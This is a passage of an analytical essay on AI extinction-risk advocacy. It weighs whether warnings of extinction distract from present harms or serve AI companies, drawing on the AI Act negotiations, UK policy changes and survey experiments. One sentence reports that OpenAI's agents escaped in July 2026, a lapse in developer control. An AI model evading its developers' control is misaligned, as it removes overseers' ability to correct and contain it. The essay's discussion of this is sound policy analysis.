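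This suggests that the timing of press attention depended more on events than on campaigns. ControlAI had won some coverage in quieter months, such as the Telegraph's story on the data-centre amendment, but none with an audience obviously comparable to Coxon's. The campaign probably had more effect on what the stories contained. Journalists covering how Britain might respond to Coxon's warning could write about a day-old bill and, by the end of the week, a letter with more than 70 signatures. Miotti's article urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot", which shows how readily campaigners used such events.

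No published study separates these causes, but the data to do it mostly exist. A researcher could count daily articles about loss of control in several countries, using newspaper archives that include paywalled titles, and record what prompted each one and whom it quoted. Britain and Germany would make a good comparison, because ControlAI is strong in Westminster and had only one named supporter in the Bundestag that spring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weekly coverage rose from 20 articles to 80 in Britain after Coxon resigned, and from 20 to 60 in Germany. The extra British increase would be:

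(80 − 20) − (60 − 20) = 20 articles

Coxon's resignation was news in both countries, so comparing them removes the part of the rise they shared. The campaign might have produced the remaining 20 articles, or they might have appeared because British papers pick up American stories faster. To tell which, the researcher would need to check how papers in both countries covered earlier AI news that involved no campaign.

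An older case avoids the problem of ChatGPT. The Existential Risk Observatory aimed to get more mentions of existential risk into Dutch news by the end of March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Anyone with access to a Dutch newspaper archive could count those mentions, see how many quoted the observatory or appeared under its staff's names, and compare the total with mentions in Belgium's Dutch-language press. The numbers would be small, but a rise confined to the Netherlands would be better evidence that campaigning works than anything from 2023 or 2026.

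## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms or serve AI companies?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and experts wrote to Rishi Sunak to object to the summit's guest list and its choice of risks. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Access Now and Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, among the signatories. They wrote that people were already losing their jobs because of algorithms and that police were using discredited software to predict crime. They complained that the summit focused instead on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

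In their letter, they object that warnings of extinction divert attention, money and legislative time from people whom AI already harms, and that the warnings serve AI companies. People often confuse these two objections. Neither holds up in its simplest form, since headlines about extinction don't seem to make readers care less about present harms, and the companies fought most of the binding rules that the advocates wanted. But Britain's AI institute kept its work on extreme risks when it dropped its work on bias, and the Commission's president embraced a slowdown only after company chiefs had proposed one.

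### Why the two agendas might not coexist

AlgorithmWatch published the most developed version of the distraction objection in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI poses long-term risks. They object to how longtermists and effective altruists rank those risks, often by multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability and counting people who haven't been born yet.

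Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law on hiring software would protect 10 million people from discrimination. Another law would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, and the future could hold 10^16 people. The expected number of lives saved by the extinction law is:

10^16 × 10^−6 = 10^10

Ten billion lives outweigh 10 million cases of discrimination, and the law to prevent extinction would still take priority if it were a hundred times less effective. Advocates often reply that governments can work on both kinds of harm. Loi and colleagues answer that anyone who compares harms by these numbers will always put extinction first, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

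This is a good criticism of a philosophy that some of the movement's donors hold, but the public campaigns don't depend on that philosophy. About 8 billion people are alive today, so if the chance of extinction in the coming decades is 5 per cent, the expected toll is 400 million deaths, without counting anybody unborn. The dispute is then about whether the probability is that high.

Loi and colleagues also accuse their opponents of treating superintelligence as inevitable. The accusation fits Sam Altman, whom they quote as confident that OpenAI knows how to build human-level AI. But PauseAI and ControlAI want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so they must believe it isn't inevitable.

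### Where does the 5 per cent come from?

Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, because no civilisation is known to have built superintelligence. Loi and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as saying that "for existential risk from AI, there is no reference class". Surveys of AI researchers collect opinions about an event that has never happened, and people who have tried to calculate the risk more carefully call their own estimates "highly-unstable".

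In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The best reply is that not knowing how likely the danger is doesn't justify ignoring it. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The lack of a reference class is as much a reason to distrust an estimate of zero as an estimate of 5 per cent.

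How much the missing evidence matters depends on what the advocates ask for. Requiring laboratories to report serious incidents places little burden on them and is worth doing even if the risk of catastrophe is small. A worldwide ban on superintelligence needs a stronger case because it could prevent major advances in medicine and science. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that a developer can temporarily lose control of its systems. This supports incident reporting and outside tests, but it is much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction. The objection is strongest against precise or inflated figures, such as the 10 to 50 per cent that Stuart Russell gave MEPs as the view of most experts.

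### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether warnings of extinction distract the public. If they do, people who read about extinction should worry less about bias, job losses and deepfakes.

The two political scientists from the University of Zurich divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and the last read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ much between groups. Participants then rated various harms.

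| Experiment | Participants | Effect of extinction headlines on views of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | AI seemed more capable of causing them (up 0.18 on a five-point scale) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Their impact seemed smaller (down 0.42 on a ten-point scale), but they seemed slightly more likely |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | No clear effect |

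The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought the immediate harms were more likely.

The fall of 0.42 in May is the one result that supports the objection. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051, where the cut-off is 0.05). In June they estimated a rise of 0.11 instead, with an uncorrected P value of 0.45. That P value puts the estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero, which gives a rough range for the true effect:

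standard error ≈ 0.11 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 0.146

95% range ≈ 0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.146) ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

A fall of 0.42 is well outside this range, so the May result probably doesn't hold for Americans. It might still hold for the British, who made up half of the May sample and none of the June one. The article doesn't give separate results for the two countries, but the data are public. None of the experiments included participants from an EU country.

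The participants could also rate every harm as highly as they liked, whereas ministers have limited time, and time they spend on extinction can't be spent on welfare algorithms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider literature, similarly interprets the experiments as evidence against the simple claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, while leaving open how the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

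### Did MEPs trade away limits on the police?

The AI Act is the best place to look for evidence that warnings of extinction took legislators' time away from present harms, because the same few people had to settle the rules on general-purpose models and on surveillance. In July 2023 EDRi's Sarah Chander described police use of AI as "the heart of the issue" (Chander (2023), in *All eyes on EU*). By mid-November the rapporteur Dragoş Tudorache was calling foundation models the most difficult subject in the talks.

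Negotiators were handling both subjects together. In a note of 17 October, the Spanish presidency of the Council of the European Union asked governments for guidance for the next trilogue on foundation models and the governance of the Act, and on "Prohibitions, law enforcement and national security". A month later Tudorache described the disputes as interlinked. His fellow rapporteur, Brando Benifei, told IAPP that Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement", which suggests he expected to concede something.

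Negotiators discussed foundation models first in the final session. On 7 December, after they had agreed those rules in principle, Eunews (2023) reported that Parliament's negotiators were under pressure to accept the governments' position on policing "almost in toto". *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes an official who was in the room as saying "We were exhausted" and that the talks turned to the bans "only after a night of negotiations", at six in the morning.

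| Subject | Parliament's position | The governments' position | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Ban | Allow for listed purposes | Allowed for listed purposes, with prior authorisation |
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in schools, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in schools only | Ban at work and in schools only |
| Using biometric data to infer race, religion or politics | Ban | Allow where linked to a specific crime or threat | Ban, with an exception for police |
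| AI used for national security | Keep some limits | Exempt | Exempt |
| Foundation models | Binding duties for all | France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct | Binding duties, heavier for the most powerful |

This looks like a deal in which Parliament got its rules for models and the governments got most of what they wanted for the police. France led the resistance on both subjects, so a concession on one could have persuaded it to compromise on the other.

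But the governments had wanted police exemptions long before anyone argued about foundation models. Maggiore and colleagues obtained more than 100 documents from the Council's closed meetings. On 18 November 2022, twelve days before the release of ChatGPT, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments later supported France. Henning writes in *The Member States' Wish List* that the Council's aims for the final session were mostly close to its original position.

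Parliament had also expected to make concessions. Before it adopted its position, Benifei said that MEPs should propose a very comprehensive ban on biometric surveillance "knowing that the Council has a very different stance", in remarks published by the MEP Patrick Breyer. CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal* describes a trade within the list of bans, in which Parliament accepted exemptions for the military and the police in return for a ban on sorting people by race, politics or religion.

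Access Now had signed the letter to Sunak, so it would have had good reason to complain if it had lost those protections because of safety advocates. Two of its analysts discussed the Act on a podcast in February 2024 (The Good Robot's *The EU AI Act Part 1*). One of them, Daniel Leufer, said a "skillful bundling of issues" in Parliament's text had made progressive MEPs accept things they disliked. He also said protections for migrants had been "just given up". He blamed industry lobbying and institutional inertia for a loophole that lets companies decide their own systems aren't high-risk. He didn't mention protections being traded for the rules on general-purpose models.

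There is no direct evidence that anyone gave up limits on police use of AI to get rules for models. The fight over models probably did take up negotiating time and some of Parliament's bargaining power. Even so, warnings of extinction deserve little of the blame, because ChatGPT had put the models on the agenda, and France and Germany caused the November crisis to protect their start-ups. Minutes of the ambassadors' meetings in early December might show whether Spain offered the two subjects as a package.

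Many digital-rights groups also wanted the rules for models, evidently regardless of their views on extinction. In Amnesty International's *France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations* (November 2023), secretary general Agnès Callamard criticised the three countries for opposing the rules. The AI Now Institute had asked for rules of much the same scope that April.

The rights groups' biggest loss since then, the Digital Omnibus's delay to the rules for high-risk AI, resulted instead from pressure by businesses that complained of red tape. Siemens and ASML, for example, wanted machinery taken out of the Act altogether (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*). More than 133 organisations and experts had asked the Commission not to reopen the Act, according to Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*.

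### When a government has to choose

Britain provides better evidence for the objection. In 2023 Sunak promised that the new AI Safety Institute would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether anyone else in government would take up the work (The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

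When ministers narrowed the institute's work, they dropped a risk with documented victims but kept the risk that advocates warn about. Ten days after the announcement, the government told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that nobody yet knew their full extent, according to a transcript on Parallel Parliament.

This doesn't mean that concern about extinction displaced work on bias, since the institute's new priorities also included crimes that harm people now, such as fraud. Britain might also never have had an institute to study bias if Sunak hadn't worried about extreme risks. But a month later, a draft of the EU's code of practice similarly made large-scale discrimination an optional risk to consider, while loss of control remained compulsory.

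The distraction objection still holds in these cases. Extreme risks can displace discrimination when an official has to shorten a list, even if no advocate asks for it and the public cares about both. In early 2024, a House of Lords committee had already warned that fears about human survival, which it considered exaggerated, must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it didn't rule out a catastrophe (*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*).

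The objection that warnings of extinction divert money from present harms is harder to test. Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. Digital-rights groups lost funding only if they would otherwise have received some of that money, and donors who give because they fear extinction might well have spent it on preventing pandemics instead.

### How a warning could help the company that gives it

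A chief executive who warns that his product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. If such warnings lead to strict rules, the rules could protect his company from competition. To use invented numbers, if a licence to train a model cost €5 million in tests and paperwork, a company with revenue of €10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of €10 million would spend half. The large company would also have most of the expertise, so officials would depend on it to explain which dangers to test for.

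Loi and colleagues add that fear of extinction doesn't threaten the companies' business. They argue that profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't, because everyone will be dead. Rules on discrimination or energy use, however, would cost the companies money now. This argument leaves out the possibility that governments believe the warning and act on it. For example, Alex Sobel's bill would make it a crime in Britain to build or run the technology that several of these companies say they are working towards.

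The companies' lobbying is the main evidence against the idea that they wanted rules to keep out rivals. Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of the companies, found that corporate interests accounted for 66 per cent of MEPs' meetings about the AI Act in 2023 and 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings about it. The big technology companies used much of that access to fight the rules for foundation models, which Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the negotiations for Euractiv, called their biggest concern (Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*). After the deal, the trade association DigitalEurope complained about a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" (Sawt Beirut International's *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*). The Act itself doesn't fit the theory well either, because most small companies fall below the threshold for its heavier duties.

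The lobbying does support the narrower charge that executives warn about extinction in public while resisting binding duties in private. Altman signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, less than a year after his company's lobbyists had told EU officials that GPT-3 wasn't a high-risk system. The warning earned him a reputation for candour, and at Bletchley the leading companies only had to make voluntary promises. The criticism of the executives is fair, but it applies to advocates only to the extent that they use the executives' signatures to make their own case, as they constantly do.

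Safety advocates' campaigns are hard to reconcile with the idea that they work for AI companies. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's office, and the pause FLI called for would have stopped OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from training their next models. Brakel and Uuk responded to the charge of distraction by saying that the same duties could serve both people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms.

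### Shared donors and borrowed proposals

But some funders of AI safety advocacy have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, the FLI donor and board member, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Open Philanthropy's work, invested in the same round. FLI can truthfully say that it has no Big Tech funding, even though one of its oldest donors has backed a frontier laboratory. Tallinn's investment didn't stop FLI from calling for a pause that would have hurt Anthropic. Such ties more likely affect whom advocates trust, since it is easier to believe the best of a company that your friends founded and funded.

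Loi and colleagues also give an American example of a shared network reaching into government. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They compare this to a foundation placing an adviser with an MEP who then chairs the committee writing Europe's AI law. The example shows that a donor gained access, but it doesn't show what Katz changed or that any AI company benefited. The evidence about the ties around Sunak's taskforce in 2023 has the same limitation.

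The British government's closeness to the companies is a bigger worry. In the same press release that dropped bias from its institute's work, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and drive scientific breakthroughs, and said it wanted similar deals with other leading companies. The technology department was seeking economic help from a company whose models its institute was supposed to test. The government wanted economic growth, so it had reason to seek these deals without any prompting from safety advocates.

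The strongest support for the capture objection is Ursula von der Leyen's offer in September 2026 to hold talks with the laboratories about a slowdown their chiefs had proposed. If those talks take place on the companies' terms, the laboratories will have a large say in which models a slowdown covers, how long it lasts and who checks compliance. Digital-rights groups and PauseAI would both have reason to object, whatever their views on extinction.
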